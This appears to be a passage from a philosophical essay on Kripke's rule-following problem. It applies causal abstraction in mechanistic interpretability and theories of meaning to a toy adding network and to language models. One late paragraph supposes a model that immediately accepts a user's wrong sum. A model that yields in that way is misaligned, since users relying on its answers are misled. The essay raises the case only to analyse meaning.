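| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Under the first labelling the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Under the second it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Engineers use such gates both ways. In a bank vault, high voltage might mean someone has turned a key, and the gate opens the door only if both keys have been turned. In a fire alarm, low voltage might mean smoke, and the same gate sounds the alarm if either detector finds smoke.

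The gate in the vault and the gate in the alarm respond to damage and interventions in the same way, so neither can show which function a gate computes. The voltages alone leave the function indeterminate, not just underdetermined. The wiring to keys or to smoke detectors, which lies outside the gate, determines the function. This case is simpler than Kripke's machine from the sky because nobody has to decide whether the gate is faulty.

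Budding can fairly say that a language model's inputs and outputs are words, which have conventional meanings, but no convention covers the thousands of numbers that pass between its layers. Some relabelling of these numbers is harmless, though more freedom in labelling them causes serious problems. For example, if we swap 0 and 1 on an internal wire and adjust our description of whatever the wire leads to, we have only changed notation, as when we switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

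### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost any object implements any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. The object only has to pass through enough different physical states, because we can then label each one with whatever state the automaton should be in at that moment. For example, a rock that warms up in the sun can "add" 68 and 57:

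| Temperature of the rock | Label |
|---|---|
| 10.1° | Ready to add 68 and 57 |
| 10.2° | Has written 5, carrying 1 |
| 10.3° | Has written 2, carrying 1 |
| 10.4° | Has written 1, finished |

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels match only what the rock happened to do. An adder must also be a system that would have written 22 if the numbers had been 12 and 10. The rock would have warmed up in the same way whatever the numbers were. Chalmers also required each part of the computation's state to have its own physical part, so that one piece of the machine holds the carry and another holds the digit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes his view as requiring the causal relations among the physical parts to mirror those among the parts of the computation.

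This excludes the rock, but it doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. The gate has separate parts for its inputs and its output, and it would respond correctly to every input under either labelling.

### Testing a match by intervention

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithms trained networks use. They rely on causal abstraction, a more exact version of Chalmers's idea. They write a candidate algorithm as a set of variables and map each variable to a part of the network. The match is good if changing that part has the same effect on the network's output as changing the variable has on the algorithm's output.

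The small network that adds column by column can illustrate such a test. The variable is the carry from the units column.

1. Run the network on 12 + 10 and record the carry, which is 0.
2. Run it on 68 + 57, where the carry should be 1, but replace the carry with the recorded 0.
3. Compare the result with the algorithm's prediction. Without the carry, the tens digits add up to 11, so the algorithm predicts 115. The network outputs 115.

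Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the prediction. The lookup table can't pass this test, because it has no carry to replace.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Icard and others trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second and compares the results. They found no group of neurons that represented "the first pair matches". They did find such a variable after rotating the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity, much as a ship's speed to the north-east is a single quantity even if its instruments record north and east separately.

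If a rotation is allowed, it is hard to say which other changes of variables should be. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same task in which one part checks the first pair and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair. But anyone who knows the final answer and whether the first pair matches can deduce whether the second does, so a change of variables produces a "second pair" variable that passes the tests. To set the "first pair" variable alone, an experimenter then has to fix one part of the circuit and replace the function that the other computes. Many people would deny that this circuit uses the obvious algorithm.

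### How many explanations fit?

Even without such changes of variables, a network can match several incompatible descriptions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search the candidate explanations systematically.

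They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that agreed with its activity, and found 45,543 in all, an average of about 536 per circuit. They always labelled the higher range of activity 1, so the total excludes swaps like the one between AND and OR.

One circuit can have two readings. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when both are 1, and 2 when they differ. A second neuron computes AND. The output is half the difference between the two neurons' activities, which is XOR. If we count any activity above 0.5 in the first neuron as a 1, it computes OR, and the last step excludes the case where both inputs are 1. If we count only activity above 1.5 as a 1, the first neuron computes XOR, and the last step passes the answer on. Both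 readings fit everything the circuit does when it runs normally.

An intervention may not decide between the two readings. Suppose we take the first neuron's activity from a run where both inputs are 1 and insert it into a run where both are 0. The output should be 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second, but the circuit outputs 0.5, and a description in terms of 0s and 1s gives us no way to interpret that value.

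Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate algorithms for XOR by intervention. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

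These were tiny networks doing very simple tasks, with more neurons than they needed. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in pre-trained language models, alternative groups of neurons are common when the model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

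Sometimes the mechanism's location is unique. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied six small GPT-2 models that complete sentences by working out which of two people receives something. Each model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, so there are 10,296 possible pairs. In five of the models, exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer. In the sixth, no pair was enough, and it took three heads. These counts depend on how often a swap has to succeed. When the threshold was 95%, some of the five also needed three heads. The result identifies which components carry the answer, but not the steps by which the model arrives at it.

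### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the intervention test excludes almost nothing if researchers may use any mapping. Under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm that gives the same outputs as a network on some task then counts as an abstraction of that network. Geiger and colleagues describe this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because it also covers what would happen under interventions.

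The main condition is that every layer keeps some trace of the whole input, so that no two inputs produce exactly the same activity. The activity then works like a serial number. A sufficiently complicated mapping can look up which input the number belongs to and calculate the value that any variable of any algorithm would have for it. There must also be some activity in each layer that leads to each possible output, so that when an experimenter changes the variable, the mapping can select activity that produces the output the algorithm predicts. (The other conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it performs the task correctly.)

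The proof shows that such mappings exist but not that anyone can find them, so the researchers trained a second network to act as the mapping. On the task with two pairs of objects, simple mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With a complicated mapping, the obvious algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and this difference disappeared.

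They then tested language models with random weights, which could not on their own correctly complete sentences that require working out who receives something. With a complicated enough mapping, these models still matched an algorithm for that task in 100% of swaps. The mapping must have supplied most of the computation, much as the person who labels the rock does all the adding.

The mapping usually failed when the researchers trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. A perfect score in the original test therefore reflected those particular names, not a general procedure in the model for handling names.

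### Which mappings should count?

The most common restriction allows only linear mappings, such as the rotation that worked for Geiger and Icard. One reason is that each layer of a network begins with weighted sums, so it can directly use any variable that a weighted sum can extract. In networks with random weights, linear mappings did not reach the perfect scores that complicated ones did. On the largest language model tested, the success of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance.

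But nobody has shown that networks must store variables linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that store a list of symbols by recording each symbol's position in the size of the activity, and no linear mapping separates the symbols. Geiger and colleagues know of no similar case for a causal variable in a large pre-trained language model. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly. They say the results incline them towards linear mappings, but they can't give a formal reason.

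*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an algorithm can recover a causal abstraction if many of the system's small parts do similar jobs, which gives their influences on one another a simple mathematical structure called low rank. This assumption may be reasonable for genes or neurons, but researchers would have to check it for each system.

Another proposal is to prefer the explanation with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Others would appeal to naturalness, as Lewis did for plus, but they would have to say what makes one mapping more natural than another.

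Geiger and colleagues give the best justification for a restriction, which is that it helps predict what a system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the explanation is that she has a general way of checking whether two things match, she should manage pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. If she fails, that explanation was wrong or too broad. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to find variables inside language models, then used those variables to predict the models' answers to altered versions of a task. A mapping that lists each input separately gives no prediction for an input that isn't on the list.

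This test doesn't need a prior decision about which algorithm the system "really" runs. It also allows explanations to be better or worse, whereas *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that on the strict definition an algorithm either is an abstraction of the network or isn't. But the new names or arrows are still a finite sample, and two mappings can both predict them and disagree about the next ones. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restrictions to vary with the system, the task and what people want to explain. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits to it, and use prediction to decide which of those algorithms are worth citing.

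The mechanism alone does not fix the rule, but how well a mapping predicts depends on the system, not on the person studying it. The column-by-column mapping predicts the effect of every swap in the adding machine, and the labels on the rock would not do this for the rock, whatever that person's interests were.

### What inspection adds to behaviour

He and colleagues compared two small systems with exactly the same output probabilities for every input. Signals loop back through all four units in one system and pass along a chain in the other. At the delay they studied, no number of input-output tests could distinguish the two. With a slightly noisy recording of a single internal unit, about 17 trials were enough to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system. They also found 30 networks that all performed another task perfectly but differed in how many units carried the crucial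 information. Two units carried it in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

So inspection can settle questions about rule-following that behaviour can't. It can show that a machine adds in columns and has no table of sums. It can also count against the claim that a machine follows quus. A machine that switches to 5 at 57 needs something that works differently once the numbers reach 57, and the column-by-column network has nothing that measures the size of the numbers. Network B does have such parts, the two units that respond only to numbers above 56.

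This reasoning works less well for a limit that the machine can't reach. Suppose the sceptic says that the column-by-column network follows a rule that stops at three billion digits, by which point the hardware will have worn out. No component marks that limit, but he can count the wear as part of the mechanism, like the melting wire in Kripke's fuse.

Inspecting a mechanism also doesn't settle which rule it follows when it almost fits one. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that matches the obvious algorithm for comparing pairs except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. As with the woman who forgets to carry, a slightly odder rule fits perfectly, and the network makes no mistake under that rule.

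## What makes an answer to a new case a mistake?

Network B outputs 112 for 68 and 57 because training on smaller numbers never changed the two weights that cap its inputs at 56. That explains the output but doesn't make it a mistake, since 112 is the correct value of the capped function B computes. To call it a mistake, we need a standard that doesn't come from the weights.

If a person enters 68 and 57 because she wants their sum, the answer she gets from B is wrong by her standard. It is harder to say whether B itself made a mistake, as the tired bookkeeper did when she wrote 115. If a cat walks over a calculator and leaves 112 on the display, the number is wrong for anyone who wanted that sum, but the cat hasn't made a mistake in adding.

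### Agreement with other people

Kripke concedes to the sceptic that no fact about a speaker makes her mean addition. His "sceptical solution" instead describes when people say that someone means addition and why this is useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say it when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and when her wrong answers look like slips in a shared procedure. Saying it helps people know whom to rely on, as when someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way she does.

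The best argument for appealing to other people to explain what makes an answer a mistake comes from Wittgenstein's example of a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. He has only his impression that the sensation is back, and nothing else could show that he is wrong. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws the usual conclusion that such a sign can't be right or wrong in any stable sense. A pupil learning to add, by contrast, can compare her answers with other people's.

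B does well at first by Kripke's test. Its answers match everyone's on all 3,249 training sums, and 112 is a less bizarre answer than 5. But it also gives 112 for 1,000 + 1,000, and after a few answers like that people would stop saying it adds.

The main objection is that a community is finite too, so everything that all human beings will ever say about sums still fits some version of quus. Kripke rejected the reply that the right answer is the one nearly everybody would give, because it is the dispositional theory applied to a community instead of one speaker. On that view, if everyone forgot to carry, 115 would be the right answer to 68 + 57. His own account describes when people may call an answer a mistake, but cites no fact that makes it one. This works for 68 + 57, where people agree on 125, but there is no agreement to appeal to for numbers of three billion digits.

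Boghossian, Anandi Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller have also argued that the sceptical solution is incoherent. If remarks about meaning don't state facts, they must have some other use, and there must be correct and incorrect ways of using them. The sceptic can then ask what determines which uses are correct. In the encyclopedia's example, a composer named Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" Suppose this is correct if he plans to write a fugue. The sceptic suggests that it is instead correct if he plans a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. If the date is late enough, nothing Glenn ever does rules this out. The same argument applies to "She means addition". Jones (2011), in *Semantic Scepticism*, also finds the solution incoherent.

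George Wilson holds that there are facts about what people mean by a word, but that these facts become complete only over time. Miller replies that the sceptic can raise the same challenge against this view.

### A practice that needs no interpretation

John McDowell thinks the sceptic starts from a mistaken assumption, that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can determine which answers are right. Every interpretation would then need another. McDowell takes this regress as a reason to give up the assumption. People do understand one another, so some understanding can't consist in interpreting. For example, a walker who grew up with signposts turns the way the arm points without first choosing between interpretations of the sign.

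Miller builds on this by arguing that once someone accepts a rule, she needs no further inference to apply it, and that training in a custom of following rules of that kind equips her to apply it.

The encyclopedia's objection is that the sceptic can restate his question without mentioning interpretation. Hardly anyone denies that some answers are correct and others aren't, and the sceptic can ask what makes them so. McDowell would say that this question seems urgent only to someone who still has the wrong picture of understanding. He gives a good reason to think the sceptic hasn't proved his conclusion, but the objection seems right insofar as McDowell doesn't explain what makes a custom one of adding rather than quadding.

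Anyone brought up in arithmetic can see at once that 112 is not the sum of 68 and 57. Whether B has made a mistake in adding depends on whether B shares the custom of adding, and calling B "trained" doesn't settle that. Miller thinks we can describe the relevant training only in terms that already involve meaning, as when a teacher shows a pupil what adding is. But we can describe B's training completely as a loop that shifts four numbers to reduce an error. McDowell and Miller offer no test for when such a loop is also training in Miller's sense.

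### What the mechanism was selected for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan finds the standard for mistakes in history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because the pumping of earlier hearts kept animals alive, which helps explain why hearts exist now. A heart that stops pumping is therefore failing, whatever anyone thinks.

The advantage of this idea is that a thing can have a function even if it fails at it nearly all the time. Very few sperm reach an egg, but reaching one is still their function. So Millikan, unlike a dispositionalist, can say that the woman who regularly forgets to carry is failing at something, if her history gives her the function of adding.

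In 1990 Millikan applied the idea to Kripke's problem. A male hoverfly chases a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. All past chases also fit a quus-like rule that gives a different angle for some speed no hoverfly has yet encountered. Millikan answers that this exception never helped any hoverfly to mate, so it doesn't help explain why hoverflies have the mechanism.

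But selection, like use, involves only a finite number of past cases. "He turned by the simple rule" and "he turned by the simple rule at the speeds hoverflies have met" describe the same successes. Millikan has to say that the first explains them better, much as Horwich says of his basic laws. Boghossian's doubt about sums that no human could take in applies to both Millikan and Horwich.

B's training only loosely resembles selection, because gradient descent adjusts one set of weights and doesn't choose among rivals. Training kept the weights of 1 on the two inputs because they produced correct sums. The two weights of −1 did nothing in any training sum, so they have no function. For 68 and 57, the first pair contributes 125 and the second pair subtracts 13, so B answers 112. A follower of Millikan can call this a failure because the selected weights performed their function and the weights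 that were idle in training made the result wrong. The sceptic will answer that training selected B only for its outputs on small numbers, and those were all correct.

### Specifications and training objectives

An engineer would probably look up what B is for. If the specification reads "output the sum of two whole numbers", then 112 is a bug. A specification can cover cases that training left out, though the sceptic's doubt about the designer's own intention still applies. A more practical problem is that nobody has specified most of what language models do. A company may want its model to get sums right, but it won't have specified how long a letter of condolence should be.

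*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to design intention to explain how a model's words can be about anything. The philosopher Steffen Koch had argued that a name in a chatbot's answer refers to someone because a chain of communication links it to the people who used the name in the training text. The paper denies that this chain exists but holds that the outputs can still have a meaning and be true or false. If the same is true of numerals, a chatbot's "68 + 57 = 112" is itself false, rather than just a string of characters that readers take to be false.

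The training objective is the formula whose value training is meant to minimise. For B it could be the average squared difference between its outputs and the sums in its training examples. B's score is 0, the best possible. The pair 68 and 57 is not among the examples, so by this standard B's answer of 112 is neither right nor wrong. We could extend the formula to all pairs of numbers, but we would have to choose a target for every new pair. With the sums as targets, B's error for 68 and 57 would be 13², or 169, but with the values of B's own function as targets it would be 0. The extended objective is therefore a designer's specification in another form.

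Barman and colleagues compare a language model's objective to a disposition, because the objective concerns types of context and so applies to new instances of those types. Their sceptic asks what justifies assuming that new cases will follow the pattern of the old ones.

An objective can be a poor standard even for the cases it covers. If a typing error in the training data gives 41 for 20 + 20, a network gets a worse score for outputting 40 than for outputting 41, but 40 isn't a mistake. If 3% of writers put 115 after "68 + 57 =", the language model that best predicts their text gives 115 a probability of 3%, even though the correct sum is 125.

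These standards can give different results for systems with identical weights. The table compares three copies of B. The first learned from sums below 57 and is used as an adder. An engineer set the second's weights by hand for the firm that pays for at most 56 hours a week, and the third fell from the sky.

| Standard | Output of 112 from the trained adder | From the payroll device | From the chip that fell from the sky |
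|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or shared practice | Wrong, since users expect 125 | Right, since staff expect 112 | Neither, until people find a use for it |
| Selected function | Probably wrong | Right | Neither |
| Designer's specification | Wrong | Right | Neither |
| Training objective | Neither | Neither | Neither |

### Does "correct" imply "ought"?

Kripke held that meaning addition by "+" has consequences for what a speaker should answer. Boghossian argued similarly in 1989 that if "green" means green, it follows immediately that applying the word to some things is correct and applying it to others is not. He counted these as normative truths about the speaker's behaviour. Jones reports Hattiangadi's suggestion that, if this view is right, the sceptic could rule out every descriptive account of meaning in advance instead of refuting them one at a time. On that view, no description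 of B's weights, history or users would by itself imply that B ought to have given 125.

Hattiangadi accepts that meaning divides uses of a word into correct and incorrect ones, as do Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, but all three deny that this tells anyone what to do. A suitcase 60 centimetres tall exceeds an airline's limit of 55, but its owner has no duty to own a smaller one. Similarly, "green" is true of grass and false of a ripe tomato, but whether someone ought to say what is true depends on other things, such as honesty or a wish to be understood. A spy who tells her pursuers that the red door is green applies the word to something outside its extension. She doesn't break a rule of English, and her lie works only because "green" has its usual meaning.

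Daniel Whiting defends the normative view by weakening the obligations. Meaning gives the spy a reason not to call the door green, but her reason for misleading her pursuers can outweigh it. Claudine Verheggen looks for a middle way. She thinks that meaning affects what someone should do only if they have a certain aim, but that this connection to action is essential to meaning, whereas natural facts have it only by accident. For example, the temperature of the sea matters to someone who wants to swim, but it would be the same if nobody did.

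According to Ginsborg, a person who means something by a word is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes each use to be appropriate, without first having to know a rule that makes it so. She can therefore distinguish network B, which takes nothing to be appropriate, from a child who adds. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a pattern of appropriate uses seems to fit more than one interpretation, just as a pattern of actual uses does.

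The critics have the better case, and by 2005 Boghossian had joined them. We can say that 112 is incorrect as a sum without supposing that B was under an obligation. If people rely on B for sums, the obligation to deal with the error falls on whoever maintains B. But this weakens the sceptic's case less than one might expect. Jones denies that meaning is normative and still concludes that the leading naturalistic theories fail. Some don't give words definite extensions, and the others give them only by assuming the notions they set out to explain.

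### Do language models take part in the practice?

Fenoglio argues that correctness exists only within shared human practices and that language models do not take part in them. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making an assertion means taking on a commitment. Other people can then ask the speaker for reasons and keep track of what the speaker is entitled to say. The bookkeeper who writes 115 has made a commitment and may have to explain the figure. When a chatbot outputs 112, its reader can judge the answer wrong, but in Fenoglio's view the model has not made a mistake, because it made no commitment. He holds responsible the people who deployed the model and those who acted on the answer.

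He thinks better models would not change this, because being a participant is a position within a practice, and no behaviour can prove that a system holds that position. He says the same of groups of models that develop conventions among themselves, because those conventions count as norms only if people treat them as norms.

This means no experiment can refute the claim, which Fenoglio says is deliberate. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. If they could, his conclusion is partly about how people now treat these systems. He also uses Kripke's argument to show that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct continuation. But that argument can't be used to separate people from models, because it also applies to whole communities.

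Barman and colleagues make a narrower point about tests. A speaker faces an ongoing practice of correction, while a model under test faces a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. A teacher can object to an answer that nobody foresaw. If a benchmark contains only sums of numbers below 57, B gets full marks. They add that even a living practice determines only which answers count as correct, and doesn't tell us what ability produces them. (They read Kripke as saying that an answer is correct because it survives correction, which is more than he claimed.)

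Horwich's theory of meaning would give a model its own standard of correctness. In *Problem slijeđenja pravila u mišljenju i jeziku*, a University of Zagreb thesis, Babič (2024) considers whether chatbots operate with meanings if the meaning of a word reduces to its use. She illustrates human learning with a small child whose mother hands her a dummy while saying the word for it. Later the child uses the word herself, and other people encourage her when she gets it right.

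To apply the theory to a model, we have to decide what counts as accepting a sentence. Suppose that giving the sentence a high probability is enough. A chatbot that outputs 112 for 68 + 57 may also accept that 68 + 50 is 118 and that 118 + 7 is 125. The best explanation of everything it does with "+" could then be the ordinary law plus some defect, and 112 would be a mistake by the model's own standard. B only computes its capped function on its two inputs, so 112 would be right by its own standard. But high probability is not a very good test of acceptance, because a model asked to play a pupil who is bad at sums will also give "68 + 57 = 112" a high probability.

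Against Fenoglio, one can argue that models already take part in human correction. During training, people compare a model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. When a user tells a model that it forgot to carry, it tries again. Nunes and Antunes (2024) come close to this position in *Machines of Meaning*. They describe language games as a series of events in which participants adapt to feedback about their use of symbols, and they think that current language models are already machines of meaning, although major obstacles remain. In their view, rules are people's models of regularities in behaviour, not the source of that behaviour.

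Vervet monkeys are born with a fixed set of calls but at first use them on the wrong occasions, and they learn the right occasions by watching adults. We naturally say that a young monkey has used the wrong call, though we don't expect it to give reasons. If this is a real mistake, there can be mistakes without the kind of commitments Brandom describes.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that start without language and develop a system of signals while training on a shared task. It argues that the reward for the task supplies the public criteria of correctness that Wittgenstein required. But a reward, like B's training objective, doesn't cover situations outside the task until someone extends it.

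Others separate the meaning of a model's words from anything the model does or understands. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod argues that models can use language meaningfully. He relies on theories of linguistic meaning, including Millikan's, rather than theories of mental content. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) asks whether outputs could be meaningful without anyone to interpret them, and leaves aside whether the models understand anything. On views like these, a model's "112" could be a false statement in a public language even if the model had no standing in the practice. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard finds that people defend five of the sixteen logically possible positions on whether models have semantic understanding. The positions differ partly in whether they attribute it to plain language models, to chatbots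 trained on feedback, or to both.

Fenoglio replies that training on human preferences turns some people's judgments into a signal without their reasons. That alone doesn't exclude a model from the practice of adding, because children also respond to correction before they understand the reasons for it. What the learner does with a correction matters more. A correction in a chat usually leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model may make the same mistake in the next conversation. A participant in the practice also has to resist bad corrections. If a customer insists that 68 + 57 is 112, a bookkeeper will show him her working. A model that gives in immediately is following the customer rather than the rule for addition.

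Network B is an extreme case of how little one correction can achieve. Suppose an engineer adds the single example 68 + 57 = 125 to its training sums. The error now changes the two weights that cap the inputs, but it changes the first twelve times as much as the second, because 68 exceeds 56 by 12 and 57 exceeds it by only 1. Training ends with those weights at about 0.08 and −0.91. B then gives 125 for 68 + 57, but about 114 for 57 + 68. If a pupil did this after a correction, her teacher would conclude that she had memorised the answer to one sum.
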